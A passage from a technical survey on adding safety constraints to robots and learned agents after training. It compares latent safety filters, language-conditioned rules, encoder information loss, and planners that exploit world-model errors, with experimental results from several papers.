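The AnySafe experiments show that a user can choose a new forbidden position at run time, a narrower result than the name suggests. The paper assumes that the world model saw the constraint images in training, and leaves unseen constraints to future work.

On the map, this assumption would affect B and D differently. The trained robot drove through B on every run, so its logs contain plenty of images of B. It never took the long route, so the logs may contain no images of D, and the owners might have to record the robot driving there before they could forbid it. A new image also wouldn't update the old policy, so the robot could still get stuck in the loop between S and A.

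A more basic limit is that the projector learned only about position, because the labels recorded only where the chocolates were. Suppose a user photographs the chocolates next to a lit candle to show that they must stay away from the flame. If someone then moved the candle, the filter would still keep the chocolates away from the old spot on the table, but not from the candle's new position.

The car experiment shows the same limit. When the team gave the filter only projected states, the car stayed safe from just 50.4 per cent of starts, because the projector had discarded the car's heading. AnySafe avoids this problem by giving the safety value the full latent state and using the projector only to measure similarity. But a rule about heading, such as "never face the oncoming traffic", would still need a new projector.

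The work needed after a change therefore depends on the kind of change. In every case below, the task policy stays the same, and so does the world model if its recordings cover the new rule.

| Change to the rule | Fixed latent filter | AnySafe |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid a different position | New labels, classifier, safety value and fallback policy | New image |
| Make the forbidden area larger | New labels, classifier, safety value and fallback policy | New threshold from relabelled pairs |
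| Forbid something other than a position | New labels, classifier, safety value and fallback policy | New labels, projector, threshold, safety value and fallback policy |

### Rules in words

A user could specify in words what a picture leaves open, for example that the candle matters and its place on the table doesn't. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2021) presented an early system of this kind, along with HazardWorld, a benchmark in which agents receive a written rule with their task. In its grid world, an agent collects objects on a map with lava, water and grass. Some rules limit how often the agent may enter a kind of terrain, some require it to keep a distance, and others apply only after an event. For example, a rule may forbid walking on water after walking on grass.

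Their agent consists of a constraint interpreter and a policy. The interpreter converts the text and the agent's view of its surroundings into a mask, which marks each forbidden cell with a 1 and every other cell with a 0. The interpreter also predicts how many violations the rule allows. The policy receives the mask and this budget along with its ordinary observations. The team first trained the interpreter on labelled data from random movement, then trained the policy with a constrained method similar to CPO.

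This design has an advantage over a filter because the policy itself responds to the rule. On the map, a policy trained with many different masks could turn towards C as soon as the mask marked B. But an agent trained without a mask has no input for one, so its owners can't add a rule this way without retraining it.

The test rules also came from the same set of possible constraints as the training rules, though the agent hadn't seen the sentences before. The test therefore shows that the agent could understand new wordings of familiar rules. One experiment went a little further. The agent had trained with one rule at a time, and the team imposed several at once by adding their masks together. Without further training, the agent earned more reward and violated the rules less than the methods it was compared with.

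*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) gives the written rule to the filter instead of the policy. A pretrained model that handles images and text encodes the camera views together with a rule such as "avoid the milk box". The team trained a safety value and a fallback policy on this encoding and left the task policy unchanged. They trained the filter in a robot simulator rather than in a world model. They then compared it with separate filters, each trained for one rule, on 50 scenes per task. The table shows the results with camera images.

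| Task and measure | No filter | Separate filters | One language filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block: runs with a collision | 76% | 56% | 46% |
| Moving a block: runs completed | 100% | 54% | 40% |
| Wiping a table: runs with a collision | 84% | 58% | 72% |
| Wiping a table: share of dirt removed | 62% | 6% | 6% |
| Stacking three blocks: correct order | 0% | 74% | 80% |
| Stacking three blocks: stack completed | 0% | 34% | 52% |

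One language filter worked about as well as several separate filters, but neither was close to safe in the two tasks with obstacles. The language filter did respond to the rule it received. When the team steered the arm towards an object in the block-moving task, the arm hit the object named in the rule in 26 per cent of runs and an unnamed one in 74 per cent. With objects that the filter hadn't seen in training, the arm hit the named one in 52 per cent. When two forbidden objects were close together, the fallback policy sometimes avoided one by hitting the other.

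The filter also handles only the types of rule it trained on, such as avoiding an object or picking up a particular block. Training it on other types would require labels, and Tabbara and colleagues tested whether existing AI models could provide them. They gave eleven models 500 images and asked whether the robot had disturbed a named object. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected only 56 per cent of the failures, so the team used distances from the simulator instead.

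## Does the world model represent what the new constraint is about?

Planning with guardrails and filtering inside a world model both rely on the latent state containing the information needed to apply the new rule. But the encoder, which turns sensor readings into the latent state, discards much of its input, and it learned what to discard before the rule existed.

Suppose the robot's model represents each place on the map only by the number of steps left to the goal. That is enough to plan the shortest route. From S, turning left leads to a place two steps from the goal and turning right leads to a place three steps away, so the robot turns left. But B and E are both one step from the goal, so they share a latent state. If the owners forbid that state, they close both routes, and if they allow it, the robot drives through B. Forbidding the move into B also closes both routes, because A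 and D are both two steps from the goal and the model represents driving ahead from either place in the same way.

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian call the set of real states that share a latent state a fibre. A fibre is contaminated for an action if the action is safe from one state in the fibre and dangerous from another. Any filter that uses only the latent state and the action must classify both cases the same way, so it gets at least one wrong. A better classifier on the same latent state can't fix this, and neither can a guardrail cost that the planner computes from that latent state.

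A fibre can become contaminated because the sensors never recorded the difference between two situations or because the encoder dropped it. No encoder can separate situations that produce identical sensor readings, but if the readings differ, a second encoder might.

### Models that keep only what reward and value need

The model that counts steps to the goal resembles, in miniature, the one inside MuZero, a system that reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi. MuZero encodes the situation as a latent state, predicts how that state changes with each action, and searches through possible sequences of moves. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, describe how it trains. The system takes a stretch of real play, runs its model through the same actions, and compares three predictions at every step:

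- the reward, with the reward it actually received
- the policy, with the moves that its search preferred
- the value, with the rewards that followed plus an estimate of what came later

This training never compares the latent state with the next image or board position, so nothing in it makes the model keep information that affects none of the three predictions.

Researchers call such models value-equivalent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines the term relative to a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of value functions. Two models are value-equivalent if they agree, in every state and for every policy and value function in those sets, on

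E[r(s, a) + γV(s′)]

where the policy chooses the action a, the model determines the next state s′, and γ is the discount factor. The survey points out that a small model can pass this test for a restricted set of policies and values and still be inadequate as a description of the environment. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) analyses MuZero in these terms. As He and colleagues summarise the result, a simplified version of MuZero's training loss puts an upper limit on the model's error about values.

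The step-counting model gives the same results as the full map as long as the value functions also depend only on the number of steps left. A penalty for entering B breaks that condition, because B and E then have different values. The model is therefore not equivalent to the world under the owners' new rule.

He et al. tested how well MuZero's learned models evaluate policies other than the one that collected their training data. They trained 30 agents on each of two control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, then compared the models' predicted values with the true ones. The models were generally not accurate enough to evaluate a policy, and their accuracy fell as the policy differed more from the one that had collected the data. MuZero limits the effect of these errors because its search favours moves that its trained policy already rates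 highly, where the model is more accurate. This preference hinders an owner who adds a new rule, because the trained policy favours the short route through B, while the planner has to evaluate the other route, which the policy never takes.

A model that predicts camera images has to represent visible things whether or not they affect the reward, so it is more likely to cover a rule that nobody foresaw. But it needs a larger network and uses much of its capacity on irrelevant detail. It can still lose a hazard, because a small object covers few pixels and leaving it out adds little to the prediction error. Wang and colleagues distinguish between what is sufficient for the task and what is sufficient for safety, because two histories can lead to the same predicted reward and still differ in a fact that the agent needs to choose a safe action. They warn that models with compressed latent states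 may also merge or hide hazards, even when reward didn't determine what to keep.

Many recent models, including the one in the maze experiment below, predict the next latent state instead of the next image. An encoder trained this way can reduce prediction error by dropping whatever is hard to predict. Mootz and colleagues cite a finding that such an encoder can reach the lowest possible training loss while discarding every unstable part of a system's motion, which is often the part that matters for safety.

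### When the sensors miss the danger

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, built two kitchen-like tasks in which an ordinary camera can't detect what the constraint is about.

In one experiment, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72 °C. The team used 180 recordings of a person lifting the pan to train one world model on colour images and another on colour and infrared images. They then trained a latent safety filter in each model, with the same methods as in the Skittles experiment. The filter with infrared lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials, while the filter with colour images alone failed to lift it in 17 of 20.

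The team also measured how much the encoded images revealed about danger. For an observation X and a safety label Y, the mutual information is

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and H(Y | X) is what remains after seeing the observation. Dividing by H(Y) gives the share of the uncertainty that the observation removes. By the team's estimate, which is a lower bound, colour images removed 22 per cent, infrared 80 per cent and both together 85 per cent.

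A simple classifier on the colour images was nevertheless right 87 per cent of the time, but high accuracy can be misleading when failures are rare. If nine images in ten are safe, a detector that labels every image "safe" is right 90 per cent of the time and detects no failures. Owners who check their failure classifier only for accuracy could easily miss a gap like the one in the wax task.

In the other task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and the rule was not to spill. Colour images removed 96 per cent of the uncertainty about whether rice had already spilled. But they didn't show whether the bottle was full, so the model couldn't predict a spill. For more than half of the movements that caused one, it predicted a probability below 20 per cent. A model that also received readings from a touch sensor in the gripper made that mistake only once in 50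 trials. So even if a classifier recognises the forbidden state perfectly, the latent state may not contain enough information to keep the robot out of it.

Kim and colleagues repaired the wax filter without giving the deployed robot an infrared camera. They trained a new world model to reconstruct both colour and infrared images from colour images alone. With this model, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. However, the colour images still resolved only 15 per cent of the uncertainty about the temperature, by the same measure, so the filter acted earlier than necessary and at more variable temperatures. The repair requires new infrared recordings and a new world model, so it isn't available to owners who want to keep the model they have.

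For the bottle, the team kept the same models and calibrated the predicted risk at which the robot abandons a pour, aiming to miss at most 12 per cent of spills. This threshold could be 24 per cent for the model with touch, but had to be 2 per cent for the model without it. Each robot then spilled rice in 7 of 50 trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the robot with touch completed the movement in 30 of 50 trials and the robot without it in 9. Calibration had made the two equally safe, but because the second robot lacked touch information, it did so only by making that robot refuse most harmless movements.

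### Overlap: the least that a filter must refuse

Mootz and colleagues propose a way to measure this effect from logged data before building a filter. They start with recorded transitions, each consisting of a latent state, an action and a label. The label is "hazard" if the action leads to a failure that the backup policy can't prevent, and "safe" otherwise.

A neural encoder gives hardly any two transitions exactly the same latent state, so contaminated fibres never appear directly in the log. The team therefore groups similar latent states, groups similar actions, and calls each pairing of a state group with an action group a cell. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains at least one hazard.

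Suppose a log contains 900 safe transitions in three cells, with 600 in one, 240 in another and 60 in the last. The cells with 240 and 60 also contain hazards. A filter that makes one decision per cell can refuse those hazards only by refusing both cells, and the safe transitions go with them. The overlap is

(240 + 60) / 900 = 33 per cent

The overlap is the smallest share of safe transitions that such a filter can refuse. Let cell j contain a_j safe transitions and b_j hazards. A filter that accepts no hazard in the log must refuse every cell with b_j ≥ 1, so the number of safe transitions it refuses is at least the sum of a_j over those cells. Dividing that sum by the total number of safe transitions gives the overlap. A filter that refuses only those cells accepts no hazard and refuses exactly this share.

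The overlap depends heavily on the size of the cells. If finer grouping splits the cell of 240 into 200 transitions without hazards and 40 with them, the overlap falls to 100/900, or 11 per cent. If every transition has its own cell, the overlap is zero, however much information the encoder has lost. A single mislabelled hazard can also add a whole cell to the overlap. The overlap is therefore useful for comparing encoders on the same data at the same resolution, but not very informative on its own. The minimum applies only to filters that make one decision per cell. A trained classifier can draw finer distinctions within a cell, provided that the latent states differ.

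### Three places to put the safety labels

Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three ways of building a filter. In a simulated U-shaped maze, a planner pushes a ball towards a goal, and a block stands in a different place in each episode. The encoders receive the ball's position and velocity and two successive camera images, and only the images show the block. Each action consists of five pushes, and the backup policy is to brake. The team count an action as a hazard when it brings the ball into contact with the block or a wall, either while it is being pushed or before it has braked to a stop. The data consist of 3,000 episodes of random actions, in which 16.8 per cent of the transitions are hazards.

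The team trained the world model without safety labels, froze it, and then trained a classifier on its latent state, which has 192 numbers. This way of adding a rule after training takes the least work.

The team retrained the world model to also predict the safety label, then applied the classifier to its new latent state. A planner could use that latent state too, but the team's planner kept the original one.

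The original world model was left unchanged, and a second, small encoder was trained on the safety labels alone. This encoder outputs 20 numbers, which only the filter uses.

They calibrated all three filters to accept at most 2 per cent of hazards. They also built 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the block's position, so that the same action is a hazard in one scene and safe in the other. A filter separates a pair if it refuses the action in the dangerous scene and accepts it in the safe one.

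| Measure | Classifier on frozen model | Labels in model's training | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Scene pairs that share a cell | 100% | 98% | 9% |
| Scene pairs separated | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |

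The frozen world model kept almost no information about the block, although the block was in plain view. The two latent states of a pair were typically about a hundred-thousandth as far apart as those of unrelated scenes. The filter refused both actions in 484 pairs and accepted both in the other 116. It still met its overall limit of 2 per cent because most hazards involve walls, but it accepted 15 per cent of the hazards that the block caused. Owners who add the rule "don't touch the block" and check only the overall rate wouldn't notice this failure.

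Adding labels to the world model's training helped surprisingly little. The encoder was still trained on its original objective too, and the extra task didn't make it retain information about the block in most scenes. This was one training run with one weighting of the two objectives, so it isn't strong evidence against the approach in general.

The separate encoder's advantage also depends on how strict the filter is. The next table shows the share of safe actions refused at each permitted miss rate. In the last two rows, included for reference, the same classifier received exact numbers from the simulator.

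| Input to the classifier | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 66.8% | 55.5% | 40.2% | 30.2% | 19.5% | 10.5% | 4.1% |
| Labels in model's training | 64.3% | 54.3% | 42.7% | 31.8% | 19.6% | 10.9% | 4.2% |
| Separate safety encoder | 28.0% | 24.7% | 20.5% | 16.1% | 11.4% | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| Full state, including the block | 60.0% | 49.6% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 16.3% | 9.2% | 5.0% |
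| Ball's position and velocity only | 84.0% | 78.0% | 69.2% | 55.6% | 36.5% | 19.9% | 8.2% |

The encoders perform equally well at a miss rate of 20 per cent, but the gap between them widens as the owners allow fewer misses. These figures reflect both how much information the classifier receives and how easily a small classifier can use it. The full state, in the fourth row, contains everything there is to know, yet the classifier refused more safe actions with it than with the safety encoder.

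Finally, the team ran the planner with each filter for 150 episodes. The first three columns cover only the 109 episodes in which the goal was reachable.

| Filter | Goals reached | Stopped short of the goal | Brake used at least once | Ended at a wall | Ended at the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| Full state | 74% | 22% | 50% | 3% | 0% |
| Frozen model | 39% | 61% | 79% | 1% | 3% |
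| Labels in model's training | 32% | 68% | 81% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 72% | 22% | 57% | 6% | 1% |

With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter, and far fewer episodes ended in a contact. But it hit walls more often than it did with the filters on the frozen and retrained models. Those filters stopped the ball in most episodes, which also kept it away from walls. The comparison comes from one simulated maze and one world model.

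The result supports adding rules after training, since the planner and the world model didn't change, but it gives less support to adding them inside the world model. The filter that worked bypassed the model's latent state and used the camera images instead, and it needed a labelled outcome for each training transition. It also judged one action at a time and relied on a known backup policy, braking. A planner that wanted to avoid the block several moves ahead would still be using a model that doesn't represent the block. AnySafe's safety value was wrong about nearly half the unsafe states without its projector, but the projector couldn't restore the block either, because it also starts from the latent state.

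### When an encoder recovers the true variables

Mathematicians can say under what conditions an encoder loses nothing. LeCun's preferred world models are joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, whose encoders learn to give related observations, such as two nearby video frames, similar latent states. An encoder could do this trivially by giving every image the same latent state. A version called LeJEPA prevents that by requiring the latent states to follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, in every direction. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove when this recovers the variables that really describe the world, such as positions and angles. They assume that:

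- the true variables are independent of one another
- their distribution stays the same from one observation to the next
- each variable changes by a rule of its own plus independent random noise
- each variable follows a Gaussian distribution

In the Gaussian case, the true variables z change according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is random noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the two observations. Let h(z) be the latent state that the encoder produces when the true variables are z. The theorem states that the training loss is lowest exactly when h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation or reflection.

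This is because any distortion makes the latent state harder to predict. Between the two observations, a part of h that is linear in z has a correlation of ρ, a quadratic part ρ² and a cubic part ρ³. If ρ = 0.9, a latent variable whose variation is half linear and half quadratic has a correlation of 0.855, compared with 0.9 for an undistorted one, so training removes the quadratic half. Klindt and colleagues also prove that, among worlds that meet the first three conditions, linear recovery is guaranteed only if the variables are Gaussian.

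If the conditions hold, the latent state contains the variable that the owner's new rule restricts, and a linear formula can recover it. Because of the unknown rotation, the owner would still need labelled examples to find which direction in latent space corresponds to, say, the elbow angle. The paper's theorem on planning doesn't remove that step, since it covers only costs that don't change when the space is rotated.

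The encoder also needs enough latent dimensions. In a test with eight true variables and fewer than eight latent dimensions, the encoder recovered as many variables as it had dimensions and did poorly on the rest. It is an open question which variables an encoder will recover, and the new constraint may be about one it misses.

The experiment most relevant to a trained agent used a simulated arm with two joints. The team measured how well a linear formula could predict the joint angles from the latent state, using R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for doing no better than guessing the average. When they trained the encoder on images of Gaussian random poses, R² reached 0.95. When they trained it on images from 10,000 episodes in which a policy moved the arm towards goals, the overall R² never exceeded 0.5, however far apart in time they took the pairs of images. With consecutive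 frames, the formula predicted the angle of one joint fairly well (0.71) but did no better than guessing the average for the other (−0.03).

The overall score measures how well the true angles predict the latent state, but a rule about an angle requires predicting the angle from the latent state. With pairs eight frames apart, the latent state predicted the two angles with scores of 0.80 and 0.78, much better than the overall 0.50 suggests. A low linear score also doesn't prove that the information is lost, because a neural classifier may recover it from a distorted form. The goal-directed data violated several conditions at once, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of non-Gaussian variables.

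Still, the result is a problem for adding rules later, because a trained agent's logs are goal-directed, and the map robot's logs cover a single route. Klindt and colleagues recommend pretraining on exploration that resembles a random walk. Owners can follow that advice only if someone collected such data before the agent was deployed, or if they are willing to collect it now and retrain the model.

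### Agents that never learned an explicit model

Many agents have only a policy and no separate world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy can still contain a world model if it is competent at enough different goals.

The theorem concerns an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the probabilities never change. The agent observes the state fully, has at least two actions and doesn't choose at random. Someone can give it goals made up of up to n steps in sequence, such as "reach A, then drive ahead, then end up in B", or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Then anyone who can query the policy can estimate the probability P of each transition with an error of at most

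√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose again that A is slippery, and that the owners want to know how often the robot slides into B from there. They give it a goal that it can meet either by turning left first and then sliding at most k times in 100 visits to A, or by turning right first and then sliding more than k times. A competent agent picks the likelier alternative, so its first turn shows which one that is. The owners repeat the query for different values of k, without looking inside the network or letting the robot drive. If the robot switches from right to left at about k = 10, the probability of a slide is about 10 per cent.

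With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound allows an error of up to 4.5 percentage points when the true probability is 10 per cent, and up to 0.47 points when it is 0.1 per cent. The second error is nearly five times the probability itself. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent need not have learned rare transitions, which safety rules are often about.

They tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents violated the theorem's assumption by failing completely at some goals, but the average error of the recovered model was still low, and it shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals. They also prove that the result fails for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because such an agent can be optimal even when its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities.

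For an agent that meets the conditions, owners could extract a table of transitions and use it to compute a conventional shield, without a hand-written model or access to the weights. Richens and colleagues suggest using extracted models for safety but leave methods that work at scale to future research. The theorem proves that the policy contains the information but not that the agent plans with it, so owners couldn't rely on it to add a rule by editing the model inside the agent. It also doesn't help them recognise the forbidden state, because it assumes a list of states, which the owners of a robot with a camera don't have. The theorem doesn't cover the robot on the map, because that robot accepts only one goal and so can't be offered a bet.

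*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random or can't observe the full state, provided that δ is below one half. The extension still requires goals that refer to the true states of the world, including ones the agent can't observe. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to observations, an agent can be optimal without knowing anything about the underlying world. A robot given its goals as pictures is closer to that case.

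## Are the predictions right near the forbidden states, and far enough ahead?

Even if a latent state contains every fact that a new rule refers to, the model can still be wrong about what happens next. Many of these errors are harmless, but near the forbidden set, a single wrong prediction can allow an action that should have been refused. There are also reasons to expect more errors there than elsewhere.

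### Careful agents record few accidents

A model learns what leads to a collision from recorded collisions, but a careful agent rarely collides. If a robot hits something once in 10,000 steps, a log of 100,000 steps contains about ten collisions, possibly all of the same kind. On coverage, Wang and colleagues first ask whether the experience used to fit a world model includes the states and actions that later decisions will rely on.

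The people who collect the data can add to the shortage. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes operators who stop a robot whenever it is about to hit an obstacle. The recording then ends in a state that belongs to the unsafe set, because the robot would have crashed if nobody had stepped in, but nothing in the recording marks that state as unsafe.

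A world model can wrongly predict safety in situations missing from its training data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) show this in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. Their simulated car had to avoid two areas, one of which it never entered in the training recordings. In the model's prediction of a drive into that area, the car jumped out and reappeared somewhere safe. World models often map an unfamiliar situation onto a familiar one, and most familiar situations are safe. A filter trained on such predictions learns that driving into the area is harmless.

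### Planning selects the model's mistakes

Suppose a model is quite good and wrongly predicts only 1 per cent of dangerous plans to be safe. A policy that proposes a single dangerous plan then gets it past the guardrail 1 per cent of the time. A planner compares hundreds of plans. If 500 of its candidates are dangerous and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 99 per cent

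and on average five do.

The planner may well choose one of those five. The guardrail removes only the dangerous plans that the model predicts correctly, so a plan that goes through B remains if the model wrongly predicts that it will miss B. On the map, the route through B has a cost of 3 and the permitted route has a cost of 4, which makes that plan the lowest-cost one left.

Real errors aren't independent, since similar plans tend to share them. That can increase the harm when a planner keeps its best candidates and draws more like them. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect on published world models, including DINO-WM. Their planner drew 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds, and they carried out its current plan after every round. On 148 problems in which an agent had to pass through a door into another room, 56 per cent of the plans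 reached the goal after 11 rounds, but only 39 per cent after 30. In a longer search, success fell to 28 per cent after 60 rounds. The plans' predicted scores kept improving while their actual results got worse. By round 30, the planner's current plan failed on 52 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

The team traced this to one error in the training data. In the recordings, each unit of action moved the agent two units in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates, and the planner found oversized actions that exploited the difference. The model's error on validation data had looked normal. After the team corrected the positions and trained the model further, the final plans succeeded in 82 per cent of cases.

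Seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner lost between 14 and 68 per cent of the problems they had solved along the way, while the other six lost at most 8 per cent. Replanning makes up for much of this loss. When the planner stopped each search after ten rounds and could plan a second time from where the agent ended up, it solved 88 per cent of the door problems.

None of these tasks had a forbidden state. Replanning should help less when there is one, because a robot that misses its goal can try again, but once it enters B it has already broken the rule.

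Tian and colleagues also propose a repair that leaves the world model unchanged. A small network takes consecutive predicted states and estimates which actions would connect them. The planner then penalises plans whose actions differ from these estimates. This raised success on the door problems from 39 to 76 per cent. It did not significantly help the six planners that seldom lost a problem, and for one of them success fell from 67 to 52 per cent.

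### A price on uncertainty

An older remedy is to make uncertain predictions less attractive. MOPO, which Yu, Thomas and colleagues published in 2020, learns a policy from recorded data by training it in a learned model with a modified reward:

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

Here r̂ is the predicted reward, u estimates how uncertain the model is about the result of the action, and λ sets how strongly uncertainty is penalized. The policy learns to favor actions whose results the model can predict well.

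Researchers often estimate the uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same task from different random starting points. The networks tend to agree where they had plenty of data and disagree elsewhere. Tian and colleagues penalised disagreement among five predictors on the door problems. Success rose from 39 to 61 per cent, so the penalty removed some of the bad plans, but fewer than their own check did. As with any penalty, a bad plan can still be chosen if its predicted score is high enough to outweigh the deduction.

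### Treating unfamiliar states as forbidden

Seo and colleagues' method, UNISafe, forbids uncertain states instead of penalising them. It is a latent safety filter with a wider definition of failure, which covers any state that the failure classifier labels a failure or that the model predicts with too much uncertainty.

To measure uncertainty, they train an ensemble to predict the next latent state. Each network outputs a Gaussian distribution, with a mean and a spread. The uncertainty is

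u = H(average of the distributions) − average of H(each distribution)

where H is a form of entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The subtraction removes randomness that all the networks expect. Take two networks that predict a single number with the same spread σ. If their means agree, u is zero however large σ is. If the means are 2σ apart, u is 0.38, and as they move further apart it approaches 0.69. A floor that every network predicts to be slippery therefore doesn't count as unfamiliar.

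With a threshold ε and a positive scaling factor κ, the safety margin becomes

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where ℓ(z) is the failure classifier's score. The filter trains in imagination with this margin, so it learns to turn back before it can no longer avoid an unfamiliar state.

The threshold, ε, also comes from conformal calibration. Because there are no examples of situations missing from the data, the team calibrate it on held-out recordings of familiar ones. For each recording, they find the uncertainty level that all but a small share of its steps stay below. They then choose ε to be above this level for all but a small share of recordings. This limits false alarms on new recordings from the same source, but not how often the filter fails to flag an unfamiliar state.

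One experiment resembles adding a constraint after training. The team trained a world model on 1,000 recordings of a simulated car that never went more than 0.6 metres from a centre line, and the forbidden set was everything beyond that distance. Although the data contained no failures, the filter correctly classified 95 per cent of the unsafe states and 93 per cent of the safe ones. But when the team raised the threshold by 0.3, the filter correctly classified only 43 per cent of the unsafe states.

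In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The world model learned from 3,000 recordings of safe and unsafe attempts, and each filter was tested from 1,000 random starts.

| Filter | Completed safely | Failed | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
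| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with a simpler uncertainty measure | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The ordinary latent filter overestimated the safety of unfamiliar actions, and its fallback policy proposed some of them. A fallback policy searches for the highest safety value, so the model's errors can lead it to choose the wrong actions, just as they can with a planner. UNISafe reduced failures by a third compared with that filter but replaced five times as many actions. With the simpler measure, which also counts randomness that the networks predict, slightly fewer attempts failed than with UNISafe, but many more were left unfinished.

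The team also tested UNISafe on a real arm playing Jenga. Only 90 of the 720 training recordings showed a failure, and most ways for the tower to fall never appeared in the data. When they replayed 50 action sequences that had brought the tower down, fewer ended in collapse with UNISafe than with the ordinary latent filter.

### When every network makes the same mistake

Networks that learn from the same recordings can make the same wrong prediction, and Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the model doesn't always predict familiar transitions correctly. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal tested this by training a world model on 1,500 recordings of a simulated car, then adding a zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's uncertainty score hardly changed when the car entered the zone, and the car hit the obstacle.

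After each step, their own filter measures the prediction error by comparing the latent state that the model predicted with the one that the encoder infers from the new camera image. It uses recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction, then takes the lowest safety value it finds within that radius. When the car entered the fast zone, the error rose sharply and the filter steered the car away in time.

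The two filters also performed differently when a simulated arm had to carry a globe past a vase. When the team fed the model delayed images or changed the time step it assumed, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled, while the new filter had the highest success rate.

Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the settings they used for the arm, the share of steps in a run of T steps is at most

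0.2 + 0.1 + 17/T

with a probability of at least 95 per cent. For a run of 100 steps, that is 47 per cent. The theorem needs no accurate world model, but it assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, and the filter's own interventions can break that assumption. It also concerns prediction errors, not entries into the forbidden set, and Cao and Bansal say that their method gives no formal guarantee of safety. The filter becomes more cautious only after it has observed an error, so it gives no extra protection if the first bad prediction takes the robot straight into B.

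### Imagining violations that nobody recorded

Xue and colleagues try to fill the gap in the data instead of avoiding it. Their method, PROCO, learns a policy from recordings with few or no violations, together with a written description of the rule. It works as follows:

1. A language model receives descriptions of the state variables, the task and the rule. It writes a cost function that marks forbidden states, with instructions to draw the boundary wider than the rule requires.
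2. The method tests this function on up to 100 recorded violations, if any exist, and on the safe recordings. The function should mark every violation and only a limited share of the safe states. If it fails, the language model receives the results and writes another version.
3. An ensemble of networks learns from the recordings to predict the next state.
4. Starting from recorded states, the policy in training acts for a few steps inside the learned model, with some random noise. The method keeps only the runs that enter the marked area.
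5. A safety value learns from the recordings and the imagined violations, using the worst of the ensemble's predictions for the imagined ones. An existing training method then uses that value to learn a policy from the recordings.

With the wider boundary, the model's predictions don't have to be accurate as far ahead. The robot that approaches a wall at 2 metres per second needs 1 metre to stop, so from 99 centimetres away it can't avoid a crash. Under full braking, it reaches the wall after 0.9 seconds, or nine steps of a tenth of a second. If the cost function marks everything within 50 centimetres of the wall, the braking robot enters the marked area within three steps. The drawback is that the marked area includes half a metre of floor that a slow robot could have used safely.

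Xue and colleagues prove that their safety value identifies every state from which a violation is unavoidable, if the true next state is always among the ensemble's predictions. They concede this condition rarely holds. Their second result allows for model error, but its guarantee weakens as the error and the number of steps to the violation grow.

The PROCO paper reports tests of the method with three existing methods on 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks. All unsafe data was removed from the training sets, but 100 violations per task were kept to check the cost functions. In the table, a cost of 1 means ten units of cost per episode, and a task counts as safe if its cost is at most 1.

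| Training method | Cost alone | Cost with PROCO | Reward alone | Reward with PROCO | Safe tasks alone | Safe tasks with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 6.99 | 1.44 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 2 | 8 |
| CAPS | 4.96 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 1 | 12 |
| FISOR | 10.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0 | 15 |

FISOR is designed for hard constraints, but without recorded violations it was safe on none of the tasks. With PROCO it was safe on 15, but its reward fell by more than 70 per cent. Some of the lost reward had presumably come from violating the constraints. The policies still entered forbidden states, since an average cost of 0.60 means about six units of cost per episode.

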